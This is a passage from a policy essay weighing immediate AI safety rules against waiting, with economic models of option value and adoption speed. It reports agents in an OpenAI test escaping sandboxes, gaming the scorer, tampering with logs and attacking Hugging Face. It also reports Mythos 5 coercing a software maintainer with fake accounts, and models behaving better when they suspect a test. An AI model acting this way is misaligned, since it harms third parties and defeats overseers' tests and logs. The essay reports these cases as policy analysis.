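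Control of the center is moving toward the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, describes a plan for three senior officials to report to Michael Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination with the Commerce Department had been difficult. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

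Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress a finding that embarrasses the industry. No one has produced an example, but outsiders can't rule it out while the center publishes nothing. Others argue that being close to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more funding, and a small office that other agencies ignore needs both. If the center published its results again, it would answer much of the criticism and keep those advantages. Researchers publish the results of the government's car-crash tests, for example, so buyers and rival experts can see whether the official verdict fits the data.

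CAISSI's troubles give supporters of waiting a fair argument against licensing, which would make every release depend on a federal office. CAISSI has trouble keeping a director. Its troubles also weaken the case for relying on the accord, because the administration controls the center best equipped to monitor the companies but has not explained how it will monitor them. The troubles matter least for rules that give information to several parties at once, such as a duty to publish an independent auditor's findings. A state attorney general, an insurer or an injured customer's lawyer could use those findings even if the federal government did nothing.

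## The argument for guardrails now and the evidence of harm

The case for adopting binding safety rules now also has four premises:

1. AI is already causing serious harm, or probably will soon.
2. The companies and existing law will not contain that harm.
3. At least one available rule would reduce it at an acceptable cost.
4. Delay makes the harm worse or harder to prevent.

This section covers the first premise and whether a rule would have stopped any of the harm so far, which cost estimates can't show. Earlier sections covered what companies and courts can contain and what rules cost, and a later one deals with delay (*Whether to act now or wait for more evidence*).

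Supporters of acting now have less to prove than those who want all new rules to wait. They need to show only that one rule is worthwhile now, while their opponents must show that every plausible guardrail is premature. Supporters must then justify each stronger rule separately.

### What the economists asked for

The best-known appeal for haste, the July 2026 statement *We Must Act Now*, has little to do with safety. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reprints all four of its sentences. The signers write that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They say it could bring "large-scale job displacement" as well as major gains in living standards. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to understand the economics of such powerful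 AI and to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it toward complementing people and benefiting society.

The request for understanding is only about economics. The request for guardrails could cover safety, but the only danger the signers name is job loss. They don't mention hacking, weapons or loss of control, and they don't propose any particular law. Daron Acemoglu, who signed, wrote on X that he wants to redirect research away from what he considers an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work.

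Vague wording helped the organizers attract signers from the political left and right, and the list grew within days from more than 200 names to nearly 2,000. Some of the first signers work in the AI industry. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI*, counts nearly two dozen Anthropic and OpenAI employees among them.

The statement counts against waiting for economic data. Anton Korinek, one of its organizers, who is on leave at Anthropic, said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late", according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Economists like him know how little the employment and productivity figures show so far, and they still want preparation to begin. Cochrane mockingly replied that policymakers would be acting before they knew what they were doing, which is fair to the extent that the signers never say which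 guardrails they want.

Two other letters are about safety. In one, 1,134 employees of frontier developers called on July 28 for a new approach to regulating automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of building their successors. Amodei was among them, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). In October, more than 400 scientists asked for an international regulator and for companies to make AI breaches public, as Nichols (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*. They also want developers to deny internet access by default to models that can hack (Kervin, 2026, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*). This request is the most specific in the three letters and the easiest to check against what happened in July.

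### Amodei, Bengio and Carson

Amodei himself once favored a kind of waiting. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but could not tell what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law would probably have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. His solution was disclosure and incident reporting, which would give lawmakers the information to write better rules later. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois.

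He now thinks rules should wait no longer. The hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, convinced him that frontier models threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He wants a law that combines outside audits with licensing, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Outside testers would examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only because of those dangers, and the law would include protections against political favoritism.

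Amodei and Cochrane therefore agree more than their tone suggests. Both want evidence of a problem before the government adopts an intrusive rule, and Amodei still applies that test to the strictest measures. He writes that AI may one day call for controls like those on nuclear material, but that lawmakers shouldn't act before the evidence justifies it. He also wants regulators to approve medicines developed with AI's help more quickly. The two men disagree about whether there is evidence yet of a problem with frontier models.

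David Sacks calls Amodei's plan a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans wait in line for driver's licenses. Kahn (2026) responds in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation is one of them, and Amodei wants to copy its regulator, the FAA. But the FAA commonly takes five years or more to certify a new airliner design, and an AI model would be worthless long before then. Amodei's analogy therefore works only if his testers are much faster than the FAA.

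In AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio, a University of Montreal computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, calls for guardrails similar to the controls on nuclear arms, with treaties and democratic safeguards. His essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) explains why he doesn't trust the companies to manage without guardrails. He says their safety work sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model, and each company believes it must win the race because its rivals would be worse.

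Bengio also writes that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". That principle is unworkable as law because no test can show that a risk is zero, and the same standard would have stopped civil aviation and most of medicine. His historical example is also discouraging. In 1946 the United States offered to put the atomic bomb under international control, but the plan collapsed within a year. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons didn't open for signature until 1968. If AI moves as fast as Bengio fears, an agreement that took as long would come far too late, and he says he doesn't expect sufficient regulation in time.

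Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks for less. Carson (2026), in *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow*, wants three things from Congress:

- Companies must report incidents that happen during internal training and testing, and must keep the logs.
- Independent auditors must have guaranteed and continuing access to the companies, working with government examiners.
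- Binding standards must cover risky internal tests and the use of AI in building new models.

His reason is that the most dangerous models are the ones companies are still developing, which the public never sees. California's SB 53 already requires some incident reporting, but it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody. If no one is hurt, a model's deception of its developer counts only when it occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company's lawyers could argue at length over whether an attack like the one in July meets that definition, so Carson's first request would add to what the law already requires.

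### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July attack is the most important incident on record, and outsiders know an unusual amount about it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety research groups.

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems and agents. About 1,200 of them still found a way to communicate on an unauthorized message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that they had a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Roughly 700 agents joined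 the attack on Hugging Face. These agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test, and the investigators found less evidence that they were after the answers.

Some accounts portray the agents as cult members. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes a message in which an agent concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Carson writes of agents sacrificing themselves for the good of their civilization. A more mundane explanation fits the messages at least as well: agents that had already seen forbidden answers, or were nearly out of time, had little chance of a good score, so the group used them for risky experiments. It is more worrying that agents often acknowledged in their messages that hacking a real company was not part of the assignment, and most of them continued anyway.

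As an example of serious harm already occurring, the attack on Hugging Face is modest. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion by itself, and had told the police, days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing. Nobody died, and no public estimate of the damage comes near the $1 billion threshold for catastrophe in California's law.

The incident is much better evidence that serious harm could come soon. A leading developer lost control of hundreds of agents for days and learned of it late. The next target may have weaker defenses than a technology company with its own security staff. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers doubt better security alone will solve the problem. It is little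 reassurance that the agents were only trying to get a high score. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* notes that they escaped, evaded detection and launched cyberattacks to pursue goals nobody had specified. These acts would be crimes if a person committed them, and a system that commits them for a test score could do the same to meet a sales target.

The investigation has limits. Carson points out that OpenAI decided when the investigators could come and what they could examine, although the investigators write that they noted every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. Six days is also a short time, and METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs taught the agents to behave this way, and whether the agents would have done something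 worse in other circumstances. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one. The evidence supports calling it a major warning shot, but the suggestion that it might be the last is a forecast.

### Twice as many software flaws

Researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. The count is not direct evidence of growing harm, because attackers exploit only a small share of the flaws, which Clubic reports has stayed near 1.4%.

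The total mostly measures how many flaws people found, many of which programmers wrote years ago. Everyone is safer when a defender finds and repairs a flaw, so a record number could be good news. The steady 1.4% also counts against the fear that AI would let criminals exploit almost everything they found.

But the total number of flaws doubled while the share exploited held steady at 1.4%, so the number exploited roughly doubled too, from fewer than 700 of the 2025 flaws to about 1,400 of the 2026 flaws. The 2026 figure may still rise, because attackers need time to use flaws that became known only in October. However, exploited flaws differ enormously in the damage they do, so the count is not a measure of losses.

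Volunteers who maintain free software can't fix flaws as fast as AI finds them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), citing a critical review by VulnCheck, reports that Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI marked 217 as fixed and listed 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4% were therefore marked as fixed, though some of the others may have been fixed without being recorded. Until a flaw is fixed, a criminal with a capable model can find it too.

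### What the tests of Mythos 5.2 measure

Developers also look for dangerous behavior before it causes an incident. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as low. In one test, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and the older Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

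This is good evidence for people who trust developers, because Anthropic found a bad behavior and reduced it by more than 90% without being legally required to. The remaining 3.1% rate still matters when companies run thousands of agents. If 1,200 agents each had one opportunity to misbehave this way, about 37 would do so. In July, the agents that found a way around the rules shared it with the rest.

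Critics often object that these tests are artificial, and they are right about the percentages, which don't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use. Evaluators design situations to elicit misbehavior, and an agent doing someone's bookkeeping will rarely encounter one.

Safety researchers worry more about a newer version of the objection, which is that the tests may make models look safer than they are. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model acts as its developer intends. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

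Suppose a model breaks the rules in 2% of the situations it treats as possible tests and in 20% of the others (both numbers are invented). If it treats 96% of actual tests as possible tests, evaluators will measure a violation rate of 2.7%. If it treats only 10% of real work as possible tests, it will break the rules in 18.2% of that work. A reassuring test result would then be poor evidence of how the model behaves once customers have it.

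Anthropic tried to measure how often its models change their behavior because they might be in a test, which is different from only considering that possibility. By reading the models' internal states, it found such changes in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites these figures from the company's own report and complains that the report gives little or no estimate of how the behavior changes, or even in which direction.

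Suspecting a test may make a model behave worse rather than better, as it apparently did in a second incident in July 2026. During a hacking test at UK AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then rebuilt the test in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did similar things.

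The July incident involved a real maintainer, which weakens the argument that bad behavior in a test doesn't count because the model took the situation for a game. It also supports the recommendation by Järviniemi and colleagues that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. For now, bad results deserve more weight than good ones, because a model that attacks people in a test has shown that it can, and one that behaves well may only have noticed the test.

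### Forecasts of more powerful AI

Much of the fear is about AI that doesn't exist yet, so it depends on forecasts. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply in November 2026. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, so the forecasts could lengthen again.

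The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, would produce AI better than any human expert.

| | AI Futures Project | Ege Erdil |
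|---|---|---|
| AI better than top human experts | 35–65% before 2028 | About 20% before 2029, through an intelligence explosion |
| Longer view | AI that replaces the best AI researchers probably in 2027 | Full automation of work around 2040 |

The two describe very different futures, but their probabilities for the next few years differ by a factor of only about two or three. That difference should decide the argument only for expensive rules. Suppose that the arrival of such AI would bring a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, and that a rule would halve that chance. With a 50% chance of arrival, the rule would save $2.5 billion on average. With Erdil's 20%, it would save $1 billion. A reporting duty that cost 15 developers $12 million in total would be worth having on either forecast, while a rule that cost $2 billion would be worth having only on the first.

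The probability of disaster in that calculation is invented, and it is the weakest part of the case. Neither forecast includes one, and a person could accept every date from the AI Futures Project and still expect developers to keep control. But AI can cause serious harm before it beats every expert. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were good at hacking and at little else that mattered.

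### Panic, and outages that AI did not cause

Sacks's charge that fear of AI is becoming a panic dates back to at least 2025, when he counted Anthropic among the "AI doomers" who slow progress with regulation, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration*. The charge was fairer then, when most of the evidence came from arguments and laboratory demonstrations. Bengio himself says in Transformer's *‘The ball is in policymakers’ hands’* (2026) that a number of the concerns "were only theoretical until this year".

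Whether a fear amounts to panic depends on the evidence for it, which varies by claim. Two documented incidents support the claim that developers can't reliably contain their agents, and one of them happened at a government laboratory that specializes in this work. Amodei's fear that a swarm could soon take over the internet has much less support. He based it on how fast AI is improving, and the largest swarm so far failed to overcome one company's security team. Carson asks for three new laws while also writing that July's attack "is not a reason to panic".

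Some critics suspect ambition rather than panic. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Amodei does have a commercial interest, and his company asked at the same time for a national testing law that could block unsafe models. Bengio has an interest too, since governments have given CAN$300 million to LawZero, his non-profit that aims to build safe AI. But the account of the July attack doesn't depend on either man. It comes from Hugging Face, outside investigators and OpenAI, which had reason to play down the episode.

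The outages of November 2026 are a better example of misplaced fear. Between November 11 and 17, they hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. So many failures in one week drew attention to AI. The Associated Press reports in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

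The NSA's outage was indirectly connected to AI. Organizations are hurrying to repair flaws that AI has found, and a rushed repair can break a working system. The director of national intelligence blamed the outage on such a repair. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), and its customers had to install the repairs. Counting the NSA outage as harm from AI would be a stretch, since the alternative was to leave the flaws open. A count of incidents meant to show that AI is getting more dangerous should exclude that week.

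### Which harms a rule could have prevented

A harm supports a safety rule only if the rule would have prevented it or made it smaller. The cases above differ a good deal on this:

| Case | Rule that might have helped | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Keeping agents that can hack offline during tests; outside checks of the sandbox | Some useful tests need the internet |
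| Mythos 5's attack during a UK government test | Containment standards that also bind government testers | Most proposals cover only developers |
| Surge in software flaws | Limits on who may use the best hacking models; funds for repairs | The flaws are already there, and rivals' models will find them |
| November outages | None aimed at AI developers | AI did not cause them, except perhaps indirectly |

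Licensing before release, the most debated guardrail, would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during an internal test at OpenAI, before any check on models going to customers. The scientists' proposal to keep such models offline would address this kind of attack much better, since an agent without a connection can't attack another company. The rule would make some research slower and more awkward. It would also need an inspector to test whether agents were isolated, because OpenAI believed that its own were.

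Incident reporting might also have helped. Carson describes a wave of incidents from May to July that led up to the attack. A duty to report the early ones could have brought in outside experts while the agents were still only cheating on tests. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI took days to realize that its own agents were responsible for the break-in. A reporting law would therefore do little unless developers also had to monitor their internal tests and keep the records. Carson's proposal includes these requirements, but most discussions of reporting leave them out.

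The incident in Britain complicates Amodei's plan for compulsory testing. To find out whether a model can hack, testers put it in situations where it may try. UK AISI has strengthened its sandboxes and monitoring since the incident, but if a law required such tests for every frontier model, more laboratories would run them, including some with less experience. Without containment standards for testers, the law could cause some of the incidents it is meant to prevent.

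## Whether to act now or wait for more evidence

People who want to see economic benefits first assume that governments can add safety rules later and lose little by waiting. Supporters of immediate rules believe that delay makes the harm worse or harder to prevent. Who is right depends mostly on how hard it is to undo a bad rule and how quickly a legislature can act once it has the evidence.

### The Collingridge dilemma

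In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the dilemma that Amodei cites. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, people have built their lives and businesses around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In 1900 a city could have kept cars out of its center with a simple ordinance, but few people foresaw smog or suburbs. By 1960 both were obvious, and millions of people couldn't get to work without a car.

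*Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, describes the risks of acting both early and late. Governments that act early risk stifling innovation or locking in poorly designed rules, and those that act late may find they can no longer do much. Each side in the AI dispute tends to stress one of these risks. The essay concludes that governments should now build up their capacity to govern AI, whether or not they expect it to go well.

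Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, so he recommended decisions whose mistakes people can spot quickly and fix easily. Only some AI releases meet that standard. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers within a day, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

Rules can also fail Collingridge's test by being hard to correct. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but the law also covered the first motor cars, and Parliament did not exempt light vehicles until 1896.

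### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. In a 1974 paper on the development of wild land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that it can justify delay even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Suppose that logging an old forest would earn 10, this year or next. By next year, researchers will know whether the standing forest is worth 16 or nothing, with equal probability. On average the standing forest is worth 8, so a government that had to decide today would log it. A government that waits will keep the forest if it is worth 16 and log it otherwise, for an average of 13. Waiting is therefore worth 3 more than logging now.

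Option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open while waiting for more evidence, favors delaying whichever step is harder to reverse. The argument applies to logging an old forest because nobody can put the forest back. Opponents of new rules can correctly apply it to creating a licensing agency, since agencies rarely disappear, and supporters can correctly apply it to releasing a dangerous model, so it doesn't favor either side in general. There is little option value in postponing a duty to report accidents, which is easy to repeal, and much more in postponing a large new bureaucracy.

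Waiting must also leave a real choice for later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies should adopt AI, cites earlier research that says a delayed decision counts as an option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act later, limited losses in the meantime, and a meaningful decision at the end. Postponing safety rules meets these conditions only partly. Congress keeps its right to legislate, but nothing limits the losses before it acts, and nobody has set a date for the decision.

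The study also describes a middle option between waiting and committing, which is to pay for a small pilot and learn from it. The closest equivalent in safety regulation is a modest rule that produces information.

### A two-year example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice between acting now and waiting depends on repeal and delay. Suppose a safety rule costs 4 a year and there is a 30% chance that the danger is high. If it is, the rule averts an expected loss of 15 a year; otherwise it averts nothing. Everyone knows by the end of the first year whether the danger is high.

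| Policy | Two-year result if danger is high | Two-year result if danger is low | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now, repeal if danger is low | 11 + 11 = 22 | −4 | 3.8 |
| Adopt now, with no chance of repeal | 11 + 11 = 22 | −4 − 4 = −8 | 1.0 |
| Wait, then adopt at once if danger is high | 0 + 11 = 11 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Wait, but legislation takes another year | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who thinks that rules last forever and that Congress acts promptly should wait, because waiting yields 3.3 and acting now yields 1.0. Someone who thinks that rules don't last and that Congress acts slowly should act now, because acting now yields 3.8 and waiting yields nothing. These two people could disagree about the rule even if they agreed completely about the danger.

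Most people would expect Congress to be slow both to repeal useless rules and to pass needed ones. Suppose the chance that it acts promptly is 50% in each case. Acting now then yields 2.4 and waiting yields 1.65. Whenever the two chances are equal, the better policy depends only on whether the rule is worth its cost this year. In this example, the rule is worth its cost if the chance of high danger is above 27% (4 / 15). At 20%, waiting would be better.

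The example leaves out permanent harm, and including it would strengthen the case for acting now. If losses from the first year continued through the second, a rule adopted at the start would avert another 4.5 in losses on average, and even a rule that nobody could repeal would yield 5.5.

The argument for waiting also assumes that the evidence will arrive whatever the government does. If companies report accidents only when a law requires it, a government that waits a year will know no more than it did before, so waiting gains it very little. A ban, on the other hand, could prevent people from learning that the technology was safe.

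The recent record doesn't support the assumption that any AI rule adopted now would be permanent. So far, AI rules have been easier to weaken than to create. President Trump revoked President Biden's reporting requirement 15 months after Biden signed it, and the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses before they applied. However, Biden's requirement was in an executive order, which is easier to reverse than a statute, and John Cochrane's nuclear example shows that a burdensome system can last for decades.

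### Economic models of a dangerous technology

Several economists have modeled how fast a society should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. In these models, waiting usually means holding back the technology, so it would be a mistake to cite the economists' arguments for waiting as reasons to delay safety rules.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may have a hidden flaw. If a disaster reveals it, some industries cannot switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there is no flaw.

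Under these assumptions, the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. In their illustration, the economists assume a 20% chance of a flaw, which would take 20 years on average to cause a disaster. They also assume that half of the industries using the technology can't switch back, and that the damage is one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

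Odd as it seems, a better technology should spread more slowly when its potential damage is large. One reason is that the potential damage grows along with the technology's abilities. The other is that rapid growth makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. If the damage is small relative to what the technology produces, faster growth justifies faster adoption. The finding directly challenges the benefits-first position, because it means greater promise can be a reason for more caution.

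The 40- and 60-year figures are so long mainly because learning is slow in the model, and they are not a practical timetable. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of a flaw has fallen only from 20% to about 8%. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same rate however widely they use the technology, and that no safeguard can prevent misuse. They acknowledge that if regulation could prevent misuse, faster adoption might be the best policy.

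Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers the case where people discover harms only by using AI, so holding it back also delays the evidence. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 a year, with a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 a year. The average result in the first year is a loss of 0.2. But full use reveals whether AI is harmful, and society can drop it if it is, so the second year brings an average gain of 0.7. Trying AI is worthwhile because this gain is larger than the first year's loss. If society couldn't drop it, full use would lose an average of 0.4 over the two years, and it would be better never to start.

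Gans is mostly concerned with misinformation, job losses and ordinary cybersecurity threats. His argument suits those harms well, because nobody could have learned from a laboratory test how chatbots would affect hiring. It applies less well to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which revealed a serious danger before customers had the model. It also gives no reason to oppose incident reporting, because people can learn from a model's use only if somebody collects the results.

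People probably learn in both ways. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two and ask which policy a regulator should choose if companies know more than it does and don't bear all the harm. They prove that the policy with the best worst-case guarantee is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how fast a company may scale up the technology that changes as evidence arrives. A company that sees private warning signs can still go more slowly. The result is good theoretical support for limits that officials can revise, but it doesn't establish where to set the cap for AI, and it assumes that the regulator can measure the scale of a technology and enforce a hard cap.

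A slower pace helps more if companies use the time to make AI safer. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI developer that first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes its original development schedule. Because the developer's computing power quadruples each year, after a year's delay it needs only an eighth of that power to repeat research that would have taken half, and can spend much of the rest on safety. In one version of the model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 75% comes from an AI Futures Project example, and nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. If safety research is much less productive than Gan assumes, no schedule can keep both the risk and the delay within the paper's limits.

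### Growth against the risk of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford growth economist Charles Jones asks how much danger a society should accept for AI's benefits. In his model, AI raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs, and each of those years carries a small chance of human extinction. Evidence on what Americans pay to reduce their own risk of death suggests that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so AI is worth running. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, which exceeds the gain, so society should stop at once.

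At a 1% risk, society should also stop eventually, because life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer. How soon depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal:

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | Years to run AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Faster | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
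| Faster still | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

Jones says he made up the 1% and 2%, and economists commonly use all three assumptions about consumption, so the range from 2% to 33% is of very little use to a government deciding how much risk to accept. The comparison of costs is more useful. By the same arithmetic, an AI that raised consumption by only 0.5% a year would justify an annual extinction risk of at most about 0.08%, or 1 in 1,200.

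Medical progress changes the results more than wealth does. In a second model, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction at the start and then produces 10% growth. Under the middle assumption about consumption, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI also halved the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would rise to 29%. This is the best formal argument for counting AI's benefits in a decision about safety, though it supports arguments about cures much better than arguments about jobs and prosperity.

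But Jones compares running AI with stopping it, which is a different choice from the one before Congress. He leaves out measures that would reduce the risk, and notes that it may be best to delay AI until such measures have reduced it. In his first model, a safety measure that cut the annual risk from 2% to 1% would turn an AI that society should never use into one worth running for years. Measuring the danger would also be valuable, because in this model a single percentage point of risk can matter more than a 55-fold rise in consumption.

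### Airplanes and the internet

American history offers an example of early rules and an example of restraint, and both industries prospered.

U.S. aviation companies asked for federal regulation in the 1920s because crashes were frightening away passengers, insurers and investors, and states were beginning to write conflicting rules. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, remarked that it was unusual for an industry to want regulation. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 put his department in charge of licensing and of investigating accidents. U.S. airlines carried about 6,000 passengers that year and more than 400,000 a year by the early 1930s.

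The law did not necessarily cause this growth. Airlines also had federal contracts to carry mail, aircraft improved, and Charles Lindbergh's 1927 flight across the Atlantic made flying popular. But the case does disprove the idea that safety rules will stop an industry from growing if they come before it has delivered its benefits. It also shows that a company can have an honest commercial reason to ask for regulation, though Vice President Vance found such requests suspicious.

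Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, compared AI to aviation in November 2026, saying, "We have regulations before an airplane can go into service" (Gioino, 2026, *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*). Supporters of waiting can answer that Congress regulated aviation 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, when engineers knew a good deal about why airplanes crashed and officials could check for worn engines and untrained pilots. Nobody has an equally good list of what makes an AI agent attack another company. The comparison is a good argument for inspection and accident reports, but a weaker one for detailed technical standards.

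The United States chose to regulate the early internet lightly. In 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which said that the private sector should lead, that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online business, and that any necessary rules should be simple and few. American internet companies went on to become some of the most valuable in the world.

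That is evidence that restraint can work, but the history gives less support to the other half of the benefits-first argument, that rules can come later. Congress passed a children's privacy law in 1998. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission asked for a general online privacy law, but Congress still had not passed one a quarter of a century later. By then, large companies had built their businesses on personal data and had strong reasons to oppose such a law. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, blame this failure to regulate for concentrated markets and secretive companies, and they point out that AI depends on the same data, cloud services and app stores.

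We can't tell from either case what would have happened under the opposite policy. Airlines might have grown as fast without the 1926 act, and the internet might have survived a privacy law. The harms also differed in speed and scale. The early internet could lose people's data or money, but it was unlikely to kill anyone suddenly, so a government had years to respond. A plane crash is sudden and deadly but affects few people. Chatbots that give bad advice are fairly similar to the early internet, but neither comparison fits a swarm of agents that spreads across many networks, because it could harm many people suddenly.

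### How quickly Congress can act

In the two-year example, waiting worked well only when legislation followed at once, which is unusual. Congress passed the 1938 drug law about a year after the poisonings, but the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. In California, almost two years passed between the introduction of the state's first frontier safety bill and SB 53 taking effect.

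In September 2026 Congress had a widely reported attack, public support for rules and requests from the industry itself. There was no shortage of proposals. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counts dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow. The main safety proposals differed enormously:

- Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a bill requiring a "kill switch", a means of shutting an AI system down.
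- Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted to ban superintelligence.
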